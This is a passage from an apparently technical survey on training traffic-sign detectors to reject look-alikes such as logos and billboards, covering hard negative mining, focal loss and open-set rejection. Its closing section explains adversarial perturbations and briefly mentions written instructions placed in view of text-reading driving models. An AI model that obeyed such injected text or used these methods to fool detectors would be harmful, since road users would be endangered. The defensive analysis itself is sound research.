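Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, used the same idea to train a neural network, so they didn't have to choose non-faces by hand. Researchers later used it to train pedestrian detectors, as Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) recount in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*. For a support vector machine, which is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin, a form of mining provably gives the same result as training on the whole collection, but neural networks have no such guarantee. The proof works for support vector machines because only the examples nearest the boundary affect the margin, so the developer can drop the others.

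### How easy negatives outweigh look-alikes

Without mining, a detector would have to train on every available negative, which is difficult because there are so many. A sliding-window detector may examine 100,000 background regions for every object, according to Shrivastava and colleagues.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. For a negative example that the model calls a sign with confidence p, the cross-entropy loss is −ln(1 − p). Each training step pushes the raw score z down in proportion to the slope of this loss with respect to z. The loss rises by 1/(1 − p) per unit of p, and p rises by p(1 − p) per unit of z, so the slope is p. The push is therefore 900 times as strong for a look-alike with a confidence of 0.9 as for a patch of road with a confidence of 0.001.

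Suppose the training images contain 100,000 such easy patches and 20 look-alikes. The easy patches contribute 100,000 × 0.001 = 100, and the look-alikes contribute 20 × 0.9 = 18. The easy patches therefore account for 85 per cent of the total, even though the detector already classifies them correctly. The table shows how two remedies change this. One keeps only the highest-scoring negatives, here 60. The other, focal loss, keeps every negative but reduces the contribution of the easy ones.

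| Training method | Pull of the easy patches | Pull of the 20 look-alikes | Look-alikes' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all negatives | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| Cross-entropy on the 60 highest-scoring | 0.04 | 18 | 99.8% |
| Focal loss with exponent 2 | 0.0003 | 22 | over 99.99% |

Picking 60 negatives at random would not help, because only about one draw in 80 would include even a single look-alike.

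These totals compare the size of the pulls and ignore their direction. Patches of sky mostly push down the weights of features that sky has, whereas a red logo pushes down the weights of features it shares with signs. Look-alikes can therefore account for more than 15 per cent of the pull on the weights that matter. The imbalance still causes trouble, especially early in training. An untrained detector gives everything a confidence of about 0.5, so 100,000 negatives would have a total pull of 50,000. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) found in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* that their detector's training broke down when they started it this way, but worked when they set the initial confidence to 0.01.

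### Keeping the hardest negatives or weighting them

The original loop alternates between searching with a fixed model and training on what the search found. This is slow for a large neural network, which needs hundreds of thousands of small updates. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that a single image already contains thousands of candidate regions, so the search can take place inside each update. In their method, online hard example mining, the detector processes two images with about 4,000 regions between them and computes the loss for each region. The method then removes regions that largely overlap one with a higher loss, and updates the model using only the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss.

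On a standard test with 20 kinds of everyday object, this raised mAP@50 from 67.2 to 69.9 per cent. Training on nearly all the regions instead gave 68.7, so more than half the gain came from no longer ignoring most of them. On COCO, a larger and harder collection, the method raised mAP@50 from 35.9 to 42.5 per cent. On the smaller test, the score for bottles rose from 37.8 to 46.5, but the score for aeroplanes fell from 74.6 to 71.2.

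The sampling rule that Shrivastava and colleagues replaced would be a poor choice for look-alikes. It took negatives only from regions that overlapped a real object by 10 to 50 per cent, on the assumption that these would be the confusing ones. A detector trained this way might never use a burger logo in the background as a negative unless a real sign stood right next to it.

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced, avoids choosing altogether. If q is the confidence the model gives to the correct answer, the loss is

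−(1 − q)^γ × ln(q).

With γ = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the loss is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy for an example with confidence 0.9 in the correct answer, but hardly changes for a badly misjudged one. For a negative, q = 1 − p, and the pull on the raw score becomes p²(p − 2(1 − p) ln(1 − p)). This is 1.10 for a look-alike at p = 0.9 and 0.000000003 for an easy patch at p = 0.001. These values give the last row of the table.

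Lin and colleagues compared focal loss with nine variants of online hard example mining in the same network. On COCO, focal loss reached an mAP@50 of 54.9 per cent, against 50.3 for the best mining variant. In a smaller network, cross-entropy with a suitable balance between positives and negatives scored 49.4, while focal loss scored 52.5 with γ = 2 but only 49.6 with γ = 5. A higher γ concentrates training more on hard examples, which evidently helps only up to a point.

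Two differences may explain why selecting hard examples beat using all of them in one study and lost in the other. The detector used by Shrivastava and colleagues has an earlier stage that discards most of the background and passes on about 2,000 regions per image, while the one trained by Lin and colleagues scores about 100,000 boxes per image directly. The studies also used the full set differently. Focal loss weights each region by its difficulty, whereas the comparison in the earlier study weighted all regions equally.

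Both studies report average precision across many object classes. Neither measures how often a detector mistakes look-alikes for its targets, so the size of the gain on these inputs is unknown.

### Two traffic-sign detectors

Online mining and focal loss can only emphasise what the training images contain. Lee and Kim (2018), in *Simultaneous Traffic Sign Detection and Boundary Estimation using Convolutional Neural Network*, point out that earlier detectors trained only on images with at least one object to find. Traffic signs and look-alikes such as advertisements don't often appear in the same image, so a detector trained only on images with signs would have few look-alikes to learn from.

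Lee and Kim of Qualcomm mined confusing negatives both within images and across them. They had 37,079 road scenes from around San Diego, each with at least one sign, and used 33,360 for training. Within each image, they kept the three highest-scoring negatives for every positive. They also ran a first version of the detector on images without signs, ranked the false alarms, and added the 5,000 worst images to the training set. Advertisements and some types of tree were common false alarms.

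Lee and Kim write that the added images significantly reduced false positives, but they give no figures. None of their tables compares a detector trained with the mined images against one trained without them. One table covers artificial changes of viewpoint, extra layers and differently shaped candidate boxes. Another varies the number of training images from 5,000 to 30,000. Accuracy stopped improving at about 15,000 images, so another 5,000 ordinary scenes would probably have made little difference, but the table doesn't show how much difference 5,000 confusing ones made.

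Their test set was also poorly suited to measuring the effect, because every image in it contains a sign. If look-alikes and signs seldom appear together, as Lee and Kim argue, most of the false alarms that mining prevents would occur on images without signs, which the test set lacks. A clearer experiment would train three detectors, one with no extra images, one with 5,000 random sign-free images and one with 5,000 mined ones. Comparing their false alarms on new images of sign-free roads would separate the benefit of hard negatives from the benefit of more background images.

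The finished detector had a recall of 73 per cent and a precision of 89 per cent, so about one in ten of its detections was still false. Lee and Kim show two of these errors, in which the detector reported a chimney and an electronic board beside a motorway as rectangular signs. They expect more varied negatives to reduce such errors.

*Intelligent Traffic Sign Detector*, published in 2011 by Deguchi, Shirasuna and colleagues, provides better evidence. Their detector was built at Nagoya University to detect Japanese signs with a red ring. They first trained it on 500 positives, made by artificially varying 13 signs, and on negatives cut from a single image without signs. They then retrained it four times, each time adding new signs and the detector's own false alarms from new video. They tested every version on the same 2,967 images, which contained 4,886 signs, and averaged the results of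 ten runs.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 13.9% | 91.7% |
| After 1 retraining | 44.7% | 86.8% |
| After 2 | 74.5% | 90.3% |
| After 3 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| After 4 | 85.6% | 90.1% |

By these figures, the initial detector made roughly 28,000 false reports on the test images and the last one made about 740. Most of that drop came in the first two rounds. Missed signs rose from about 410 to 480.

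Since the positives also grew, the table alone can't show that the negatives caused the improvement. Deguchi and colleagues therefore compared the method with their earlier one, which gathered new signs in the same way but no new negatives. The earlier method's recall stayed high, but its precision did not improve. The new method did better overall even when it started from one sign-free image and the old one from ten. This is good evidence that the mined negatives raised precision. The size of the gain is less informative, because almost any detector trained on the background of one photograph would benefit a lot from more background.

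The Nagoya system also labelled its new examples automatically. It treated a detection as background if the detection failed to recur in neighbouring frames and in slightly shifted windows. This rule is good at catching flickering errors on leaves and walls, but it would not work for many look-alikes. A restaurant logo that triggers the detector in frame after frame would never become a negative, and if it came close enough to the camera, the system might even add it to the training set as a sign. A person still has to check these persistent errors.

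### What the false alarms have in common

A developer can also use a ranked list of false alarms to find what the training data lacks, by sorting it into groups of similar objects, such as round red logos, rectangular panels or pictures of signs on posters. Counting objects is better than counting frames, because one logo in view for four seconds at 25 frames a second produces 100 false alarms.

Next, the developer compares each group with the training set. Suppose the set contains 5,000 round objects with a red rim, and all but five are signs. A round shape and a red rim then predict a sign 99.9 per cent of the time, so the model gains little by learning anything else. If the developer adds 1,000 round red logos, the figure drops to 83 per cent, and the model has to use the symbol inside the rim as well. The wordless octagons had the same effect in the detector with three features.

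The errors that Lee and Kim describe fit this pattern. Their network sorted signs only by shape, into rectangles, diamonds and octagons. American rectangular signs vary widely in colour and text, so their outline is one of the few features they share, and advertisements, chimneys and electronic boards have it too. Despite these look-alikes, precision was about the same for rectangles as for diamonds (89.5 against 88.7 per cent), but recall was much lower (70.5 against 87.7 per cent). Perhaps training against so many rectangular non-signs lowered the scores of real rectangular signs, but the variety of those signs could explain the lower recall equally well.

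Sung and Poggio used a computer to group faces into six typical kinds and face-like non-faces into another six. Their detector judged each image patch by its distance from all twelve. For comparison, they built a version with twelve kinds of face and no non-faces. On 23 photographs containing 149 faces, most with cluttered backgrounds, the original found 79.9 per cent of the faces and raised five false alarms, while the faces-only version found 69.6 per cent and raised 74. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of mining confusing negatives, because both versions presumably trained on the same patches. But it suggests that false alarms fall into recognisable groups, and that a detector can use those groups.

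For round red logos, the developer should collect more brands than the mining found. Real signs of an unfamiliar type need their own class or the label "unknown sign" and should not be used as negatives. The electronic board in San Diego stands by the road to inform drivers, so whether reporting it is an error depends on how the developer has defined a sign.

### Real signs among the mined negatives

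The small signs that annotators overlook distort test scores and also end up among the mined negatives. This happens because mining picks the negatives with the highest scores, and a detector gives a real sign a high score.

Suppose annotators have marked 100,000 images as free of signs, but 1 per cent of them contain one. A detector with 90 per cent recall will find 900 of these 1,000 signs. If it also makes 2,100 mistakes, 30 per cent of its supposed false alarms are real signs. For a better detector that finds the same 900 signs but makes only 300 mistakes, the figure is 75 per cent. Training on these detections as negatives without checking them would mostly teach the detector to ignore signs.

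Focal loss makes such errors more harmful. A robust loss gives less weight to examples with very large errors because these may be mistakes in the data, and Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as doing the opposite. If the detector correctly scores an unlabelled sign at 0.99, that sign pulls as hard as 990 easy patches with a score of 0.001 under cross-entropy, and as hard as about 350 million of them under focal loss with exponent 2. Keeping only the top-scoring negatives has a similar effect, because the unlabelled sign takes up one of the few places kept for negatives every time its image comes up.

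The most direct remedy is to have a person check the highest-scoring reports before they enter the training set. This is practical because the list is short compared with the footage. If a report turns out to be a real sign, the developer gains a positive example that the annotators missed.

Partly visible signs need a third label, "ignore", which keeps a region out of training. Deguchi and colleagues found that their system sometimes gathered images containing part of a sign as background, which made the detector less accurate. Lin and colleagues use an ignore label for candidate boxes that overlap a real object by 40 to 50 per cent, which is too little to count as a detection but too much to count as background. Lee and Kim left out every training image with a partly hidden sign, mainly because the sign's corners are difficult to mark accurately.

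### When mining costs real signs

Even when every label is correct, mining can reduce false alarms but increase missed signs, because it changes the proportions of signs and look-alikes in the training set. Suppose 95 of every 100 blurred red discs on the road are signs. After mining, the training set may contain as many blurred red logos as blurred red signs. If the model can't tell the two apart, its confidence that each one is a sign falls from 0.95 to about 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.8 the car no longer reports any of them.

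Sung and Poggio saw something similar when they tried a simpler classifier, which gave each patch the label of the most similar training example. On a set of high-quality portraits, it found only 65.1 per cent of the faces and made one false report, whereas their neural network found 96.3 per cent and made three. They believed this was because the training set had ten non-faces for every face, so a face near the boundary between the two classes was likely to have a non-face as its nearest neighbour.

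Too much weight on the negatives can ruin a neural network as well. Lin and colleagues varied the balance between positives and negatives in ordinary cross-entropy training. The mAP@50 was 49.4 per cent with three quarters of the weight on positives, 46.7 per cent with equal weights, 16.0 per cent with three quarters on negatives, and zero with nine tenths on negatives.

A developer can limit the loss by changing the amount of mined data, its weight in training or the threshold. The right check is to compare the full precision-recall curves measured on ordinary driving before and after retraining. If the new curve lies above the old one, the detector has become better at separating signs from look-alikes. If the detector has only moved along the old curve, raising the threshold would have had the same effect without retraining.

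Improving the curve often requires more positives, especially signs that are rare or hard to read. *Active search* looks for these by ranking unlabelled images, much as mining does. In *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (2021), Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues trained a classifier on 18,306 cropped signs that included only one example of each of 25 rare classes. They then ranked 38,284 unlabelled signs by the classifier's confidence in each rare class, labelled the top 50 for each, added them to the training set and repeated the process.

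The classifier gave even correct candidates very low confidences. For one sign, 16 of the top 20 candidates were correct, although none had a confidence above 0.1. When a class has so few examples, the classifier learns that it is almost never the right answer and gives every candidate a low score. But the real examples still score higher than the rest, so sorting by score puts them near the top. The first round found an average of 22 new examples per rare class, compared with fewer than five when images were chosen at random or because the classifier was least certain about them.

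After three rounds, the F1 score for the rare classes had risen from 0.17 to 0.72. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. The search worked about as well when it started from a drawing of the sign instead of a photograph, at least for the five classes tested. The validation set held only two or three images of each rare class, so the score for any single class is uncertain.

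Jaghouar and colleagues searched a pool that contained only real signs. In raw footage, a search for a rare red disc would also bring up restaurant logos. These make checking slower, but the person sorting the results collects hard negatives along with the rare positives.

### Known look-alikes and billboards

A drop in false alarms on the mined footage proves little, since the detector trained on those images. Suppose a detector makes 300 false alarms on the mined footage and 300 on a similar drive through another town. If retraining cuts these to 10 on the mined footage and 150 in the other town, it has halved the false alarms on new roads, and the extra improvement on the old footage comes from memorising particular objects. Keeping whole brands and towns out of the mining makes it possible to measure this difference. Limiting the number of images per object also helps, because otherwise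 one long wait at traffic lights beside a burger restaurant could fill the training set with a single logo.

Pictures of signs cause a different problem because, in a tight crop, a model can't tell a stop sign on a billboard from a real one, however the images are labeled. With 100 such billboards as negatives and 900 real stop signs as positives, the model's confidence for both settles at about 0.9. A car that stops only when confidence exceeds 0.95 would then ignore every stop sign, and one with a threshold of 0.85 would still stop for the billboard.

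The developer can avoid this by training on a wider view that includes the edge of the poster or the missing post. The developer can also make "picture of a sign" a separate label, but the model still needs the wider view to learn the difference. If the wider view is still ambiguous, the region should get the ignore label, and a later part of the system that can use the map or several frames should decide. That later part should also handle real speed-limit signs meant for an exit lane. The detector should still find these signs, so the annotation should record separately whether an object is a sign and whether it applies to the driver.

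## Teaching a model to answer "not a sign"

Mining finds confusing negatives, but the model also needs a way to reject them. A classifier that outputs only sign classes cannot do this by itself, because softmax divides all of its confidence among the signs. The developer can add a rule that rejects inputs based on the trained classifier's outputs, or change the training so that non-signs produce different outputs from signs.

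### Rules for a finished classifier

Suppose a classifier knows K signs and gives an input the raw scores z_1 to z_K. The simplest rule accepts the best class c only if its softmax confidence,

p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)),

exceeds a threshold. This rule needs no negatives in training. It fails when a logo scores poorly on every class but less poorly on one of them.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away. Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, write it as

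E = −T × ln(e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)),

where T is a constant, here 1. High raw scores give a low energy, so the system rejects any input whose energy is above a threshold. Adding 9 to every raw score leaves the softmax confidences unchanged but lowers the energy by 9. This rule needs no negatives either, but it has a weak foundation. Cross-entropy training depends only on the differences between scores, so it never fixes their overall level, and a logo that shares several features with a sign can still get high ones.

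A distance rule looks one step earlier, at the features φ from which the network computes its raw scores. The developer runs the training images through the finished network and averages the features of each class to get a centre μ_c. A new input is acceptable if it lies close enough to some centre. OpenMax, an early method that Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, uses the cosine distance 1 − cos(φ, μ_c) and compares it with the largest distances among the training images of that class. Another common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

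d_c = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c),

where Σ describes how the features vary within the classes. A difference counts for less in a direction in which images of the same sign already vary a lot.

Distance rules need stored features but no negative examples. Some developers also add a training loss that pulls the features of each class together, which makes the distances more informative. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) describes a family of such losses. But if the network relies on redness and roundness, the features of a round red logo will lie close to those of the signs. As Bisgin and colleagues point out, no rule added after training can separate inputs that overlap in feature space. A distance rule can also reject a real sign under snow, because the sign's features lie far from the average for clean signs.

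### Three inputs under two rules

The three-sign classifier from earlier gave a stop sign and a weakly matching red logo the same confidence, 0.997. Suppose it also sees a sign it was never trained on, the white disc with a red ring that closes a road to all vehicles. It looks much like a speed limit sign without the number. Under one rule, the system accepts an input if its confidence is above 0.9; under the other, it accepts an input if its energy is below −5.

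| Input | Raw scores (stop, no entry, 30 km/h) | Highest confidence | Confidence rule | Energy | Energy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 10, 4, 3 | 0.997 | Accept as "stop" | −10.0 | Accept as "stop" |
| Shop logo | 1, −5, −6 | 0.997 | Accept as "stop" | −1.0 | Reject |
| Untrained sign | 2, 5, 6 | 0.72 | Reject | −6.3 | Accept as "30 km/h" |

Each rule makes one mistake. The confidence rule reports the logo as a stop sign, and the energy rule shows the driver a 30 km/h limit that doesn't exist. Energy measures how much evidence there is for any sign at all (lower energy means more evidence), and confidence measures how clearly one sign beats the others. A system that uses both can reject the logo because its energy is high, and report the third input as an unknown sign because its energy is low but no class clearly wins.

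Combining the two rules catches only look-alikes with low raw scores. A logo with raw scores of 7, 1 and 0 has an energy of −7.0 and a confidence of 0.997, so it passes both rules, and the model has to be trained to reject it.

### Changing the training

The oldest remedy is a background class, an extra output z_(K+1) for everything that isn't a sign. The confidence for sign c becomes

p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K) + e^(z_(K+1))).

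If training on logos gives the shop logo a background score of 5, the model's confidence in "stop" drops from 0.997 to 0.02. The method needs negatives labelled as background, usually a great many, so developers often reduce their weight to keep them from dominating the loss. Its weakness is that a single output has to recognise trees, chimneys, posters and logos. A look-alike that resembles none of the training negatives can get a low background score, and the softmax then gives the sign classes nearly the same probabilities as it would without a background output.

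The alternative is to keep the K outputs and train the classifier to be uncertain about negatives. For a negative, the target is the same confidence, 1/K, for every sign, and the loss is

−(λ/K) × (ln p_1 + … + ln p_K),

where λ sets the weight of the negatives. For the shop logo, with λ = 1, this loss is 4.34. It falls to its minimum of 1.10 when all three confidences are equal, and an ordinary confidence threshold then rejects the logo. Outlier exposure uses this loss with a large, varied collection of unrelated images. The entropic open-set loss, which Bisgin and colleagues tested, is the same with λ = 1.

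Raw scores of 8, 8 and 8 give the same equal confidences as 0, 0 and 0, so equal confidences don't require low scores. Objectosphere, an extension of the entropic loss, therefore adds a penalty based on the length of the feature vector φ. The penalty is proportional to ‖φ‖² for a negative and to max(ξ − ‖φ‖, 0)² for a sign, which pushes negatives towards zero and signs to a length of at least ξ. The system can then use this length, much like the energy score, as a second way to tell negatives from signs.

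Both losses need negatives and can lower accuracy on the known classes. Bisgin and colleagues ran three tests, two of which used negatives that closely resembled the known classes. In those two, the entropic loss lowered ordinary accuracy from 68.3 to 66.4 per cent and from 77.7 to 76.3 per cent. In all three, the entropic loss with a confidence threshold separated known from unknown images better than a background class did. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because they reduced the weight of the negatives for the background class but not for the entropic loss.

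### Random outliers and hard ones

Random outliers teach the model little, as easy background patches do in mining. Under the uncertainty loss with λ = 1, training on a negative lowers the raw score of class c in proportion to p_c − 1/K. In the three-sign classifier, this difference for the top class is only 0.007 for a picture of a sofa with a top confidence of 0.34, but 0.66 for the shop logo.

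ATOM (2021) and POEM (2022) search a large pool of outliers for the useful ones, much as hard negative mining searches sign-free footage. ATOM scores a random sample of the pool with the current model, sorts it by difficulty and trains on a band of hard outliers, with a setting that controls how close to the hardest end the band begins. It also alters the chosen images to make them harder still, a form of worst-case training. POEM keeps a statistical estimate of where the boundary between known images and outliers might lie. In each round, it randomly draws one plausible boundary from this estimate and picks the outliers nearest to it. The random draw leads it to explore different parts of the pool.

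*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of rejection methods, includes four methods trained with outliers in its main results table, but not ATOM or POEM. Other evidence supports the principle behind those two. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that models tuned on outliers very similar to CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, consistently scored higher than models tuned on other outliers. Bisgin and colleagues also chose negatives similar to the known classes, because earlier work had found that unrelated ones don't help.

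### Near and far inputs in OpenOOD

OpenOOD tests how well a model rejects "near" and "far" inputs from outside its known classes. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near inputs as closer to the known classes in meaning or appearance. For a sign classifier, a restaurant logo would be near and a field of grass would be far.

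The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random known image gets a higher acceptance score than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues for ResNet-50, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes treated as known.

| Rejection method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
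| Distance to nearest training images (KNN) | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ASH, with AugMix in training | 82.2% | 96.1% |

ASH removes the weaker activations in a late layer of the network before computing the score, and AugMix trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image. Replacing the softmax threshold with ASH eliminates 71 per cent of the ranking errors on far inputs but only 9 per cent on near inputs. A developer who judged these methods on far inputs would greatly overestimate how much they help with logos.

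Part of the gap arises because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how difficult they were for the methods. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, the softmax threshold did slightly better on near inputs (80.3 per cent) than on far ones (77.8). Far inputs therefore aren't always easy, but the small gain on near inputs is still a real result.

Training on outliers helped mainly when the test images resembled those outliers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the near score from 80.3 to 88.3 per cent and the far score from 77.8 to 81.4 per cent. The training outliers used there were similar to one of the near test sets but shared no classes with it. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, outlier exposure raised the near score from 83.3 to 84.8 per cent and lowered the far score from 90.1 to 89.0 per cent.

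Later methods have made large gains on far inputs. *OODD* (2025), which updates a dictionary of features while the system is running, reports a far AUROC of 93.6 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.4 for KNN. On near inputs, it performs about as well as other methods. *RankOOD* (2025), which uses the order in which a classifier ranks its classes, reports better results on far inputs than every method trained on outliers, for both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On near inputs, outlier exposure still performed better.

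Newer benchmarks have made the tests finer or harder. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a category of extreme inputs beyond the far ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) instead takes its unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set. This should address an old complaint, recorded in *OpenOOD* (2022), that a method could pass early tests by detecting superficial differences between two collections of pictures.

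The most worrying result for cars in *OpenOOD v1.5* is that methods get worse at telling known objects from unknown ones when the known objects look unusual. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes and counted them as known. The softmax threshold's near score then fell from 76.0 to 60.8 per cent, and its far score from 85.2 to 72.3. Many methods evidently treat an unusual picture of a familiar object as an unknown object. A sign system with this fault would correctly reject look-alikes on a clear day, but it would also reject real stop signs in fog.

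### An unfamiliar sign is still a sign

Most of these tests have only one kind of rejection, but a car needs to distinguish objects that aren't signs from signs it doesn't know. It should ignore a burger logo but label an unfamiliar sign as a sign of unknown class, so that it can warn the driver or save the image for its developers.

General methods for finding unknown objects don't make this distinction. Fontanel and colleagues train a detector to report unlabelled objects, such as a wild animal on a country road. Their method uses regions of the training images that look strongly like objects but hardly overlap any labelled object as examples of an "unknown" class. This makes sense for obstacles, but it would put a restaurant logo and an unfamiliar road sign in the same class.

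Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, argue that "detect every unknown object" isn't a well-defined task, because it's unclear whether a car's wheel or wing mirror counts as an object. They propose a narrower task, in which the detector must find unknown members of a known family. If the family is traffic signs, the detector should report an unfamiliar sign as unknown and ignore a chimney.

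Hosoya and colleagues tested this on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which has about 52,000 street images from around the world with 260,000 labelled signs in 400 classes. The images have no region labels, so they grouped signs that tend to appear in the same pictures. They used the largest group, with 230 classes, as the known signs. The other two groups, with 55 and 115 classes, represented signs from a region new to the detector. They measured average precision over overlap requirements from 50 to 95 per cent, which is stricter than mAP@50.

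| Detector | Known signs | Unknown signs (mean of three tests) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDet | 51.8 | 9.9 |
| VOS | 48.0 | 2.4 |
| ORE | 41.2 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN with a simple rule | 48.2 | 3.0 |
| FCOS with a simple rule | 41.7 | 4.4 |

The simple rule calls an object unknown if its best class score isn't much higher than its second-best. For Faster R-CNN, the limit was a ratio of 3 between the two scores. The untrained sign in the worked example has a ratio of 2.7, so the rule would correctly call it unknown. The shop logo has a ratio of about 400, so it would pass as a known sign. On photographs of animals, the same rule with FCOS scored 41.8 for unknown species and beat all three specialised methods, but it barely worked on signs.

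OpenDet, which trains the features of each known class to lie close together and away from those of other classes, did best on signs. Hosoya and colleagues consider even its score too low for practical use. VOS and ORE did worse, although their settings were chosen using examples of unknown signs. In the example images, detectors miss some unfamiliar signs and report others as known ones. Average precision combines these errors, so it doesn't show how often a car would display a wrong sign and how often it would display nothing.

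It isn't clear why signs are so much harder than animals. One likely reason is that many signs differ only in a small symbol, so an unfamiliar sign looks almost like a known one to the detector.

The usual test for detectors can hide a failure to detect unfamiliar signs. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), the test runs the detector on images from other collections and counts every detection as wrong, even if the box surrounds a real unknown object. It then measures how well a confidence score flags these detections. If the detector misses an unfamiliar sign, it produces no box, so the miss doesn't affect the test result.

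Separate outputs for "is this a sign?" and "which sign is it?" would probably work better. Unfamiliar signs would be positive examples for the first output and examples of uncertainty for the second. Logos would be negative examples for the first and would not be used to train the second. The 27 classes left out of GTSRB would have been useful as unfamiliar signs.

### Training on every sign in the book

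Another way to deal with unfamiliar signs is to train the classifier on more of them. In 2012, Greenhalgh and Mirmehdi argued in *Traffic Sign Recognition Using MSER and Random Forests* that a classifier should be trained on all of a country's signs, including those the car doesn't need. A classifier trained only on speed limits may label a similar-looking weight limit as one of them. If it is also trained on weight limits, it can label the sign correctly, and the car can ignore it. They added that tests with few classes make a system look more accurate than it is, because they leave out signs it would have confused.

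Collecting photographs of every rare sign would take too long, so they used official drawings of 132 British signs without text from the Department for Transport's image database. They made 1,200 distorted copies of each, randomly varying the angle, brightness, blur and background. Their classifier first sorted each candidate by shape or rejected it as background, then named the symbol.

In three videos containing 57 signs, the system correctly named 50, gave four the wrong name and mistook background for a sign six times. An older system, rebuilt for comparison, named 19 correctly, misnamed eight and mistook background for a sign 17 times. The two systems also differed in how they found and classified candidates, so the result doesn't show how much the complete set of signs contributed. A fair test would be to train the same classifier with and without the extra classes and count how often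 it mistakes the extra signs for the original ones.

The argument is still good, and it's easier to follow for signs than for most objects. A government publishes a finite, illustrated list of its signs, but no such list exists for things that merely look like signs. Unfamiliar signs will still turn up at borders or when the law changes.

### Does training on negatives carry over to unseen ones?

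No collection of negatives can cover everything a car might pass, but it doesn't need to if training on some look-alikes also helps with others. Bisgin and colleagues measured whether it does, using ImageNet photographs. They trained ResNet-50 with and without the entropic loss, then tested it on new pictures of the negative classes used in training and on pictures of classes that were not in the training data.

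In the first test, the known classes were dogs, the negatives were other four-legged animals, and the unseen classes were dissimilar things such as vehicles and food. In the second, both the known classes and the negatives were dogs, and the unseen classes were other four-legged animals. In the third, all three groups came from similar categories. The table gives the AUROC of a confidence threshold.

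| Test | Trained negative classes, without and with the loss | Errors removed | Unseen classes, without and with the loss | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant unseen classes | 78.1% → 99.3% | 97% | 88.1% → 96.6% | 71% |
| Other four-legged animals | 70.2% → 91.8% | 72% | 77.3% → 81.8% | 20% |
| Similar unseen classes | 73.6% → 91.2% | 67% | 80.1% → 83.4% | 17% |

So the training also helps with unseen classes, but only a little when they resemble the known ones. A background class did worse. In the second test, it lowered the score on unseen classes from 77.3 to 76.2 per cent, although it helped a lot with the negatives the model had trained on.

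Developers can also make artificial negatives by blending the features of two known classes, as the PROSER method does. At a threshold that accepts 10 per cent of unseen images, adding PROSER to the entropic loss slightly increased the share of correctly named images in the first two tests but reduced it in the third.

An unseen restaurant logo is closest to the third test, since it resembles both the signs and the logos used in training. The comparison is loose because two round red logos may be more alike than two ImageNet classes, so training on one logo may help more with the other. The tests included neither logos nor billboards, and they used only one type of network. But their results give no reason to expect that training a detector on a few hundred brands' logos will teach it to reject all others.

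Training on some kinds of negative transfers only partly to others. In the third test, with a threshold that accepts 10 per cent of the trained kinds of negative, the classifier correctly names 65.6 per cent of the known images. Accepting only 10 per cent of the unseen kinds requires a stricter threshold, which lowers that figure to 56.8 per cent. A developer who sets the threshold using familiar logos will therefore get more false alarms from unfamiliar ones than the test results suggested, and correcting this with a stricter threshold will make the car miss more real signs.

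## Look-alikes and altered signs made by an attacker

Restaurant logos and billboards resemble signs by accident, but an attacker can deliberately search for a picture that a particular model misreads. Some published attacks change a real sign so that the system misses or misclassifies it. Others make the system report a sign where people see only an advertisement or a sticker. A newer kind of attack places written instructions in view of a driving model that can read text.

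### Why a computed input differs from a found one

An object that happens to look like a sign shares a few strong features with it, such as colour and outline, but an attacker can compute an input that uses thousands of weak features at once. Suppose a very simple detector takes a weighted sum of the brightness values in an image, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels has 3,072 of these values, each between 0 and 1. A red logo gets a raw score of −3, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.05.

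Suppose every value changes by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Each change moves the score by 0.002. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.11. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 6.1 and the logo's confidence rises to 0.96. To a person, both altered logos look like the original.

Training on the logo as a negative example may have lowered its raw score from 2 to −3. That is enough on an ordinary street, where dirt and shadows aren't arranged to raise the score, but an attacker can still use the detector's weights to compute thousands of small changes that together raise it. Resistance to computed changes doesn't protect against existing look-alikes either, because an unfamiliar logo isn't a small change to any training image. In the Spurious ImageNet comparison, the two networks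 trained to resist adversarial examples still relied on misleading cues.

Attacks on the road are harder than attacks on image files because printing and filming destroy very small changes. The physical attacks below therefore use changes that people can see, which makes some of them more like look-alikes that occur without an attacker.

### The altered stop signs of 2017 and the reply

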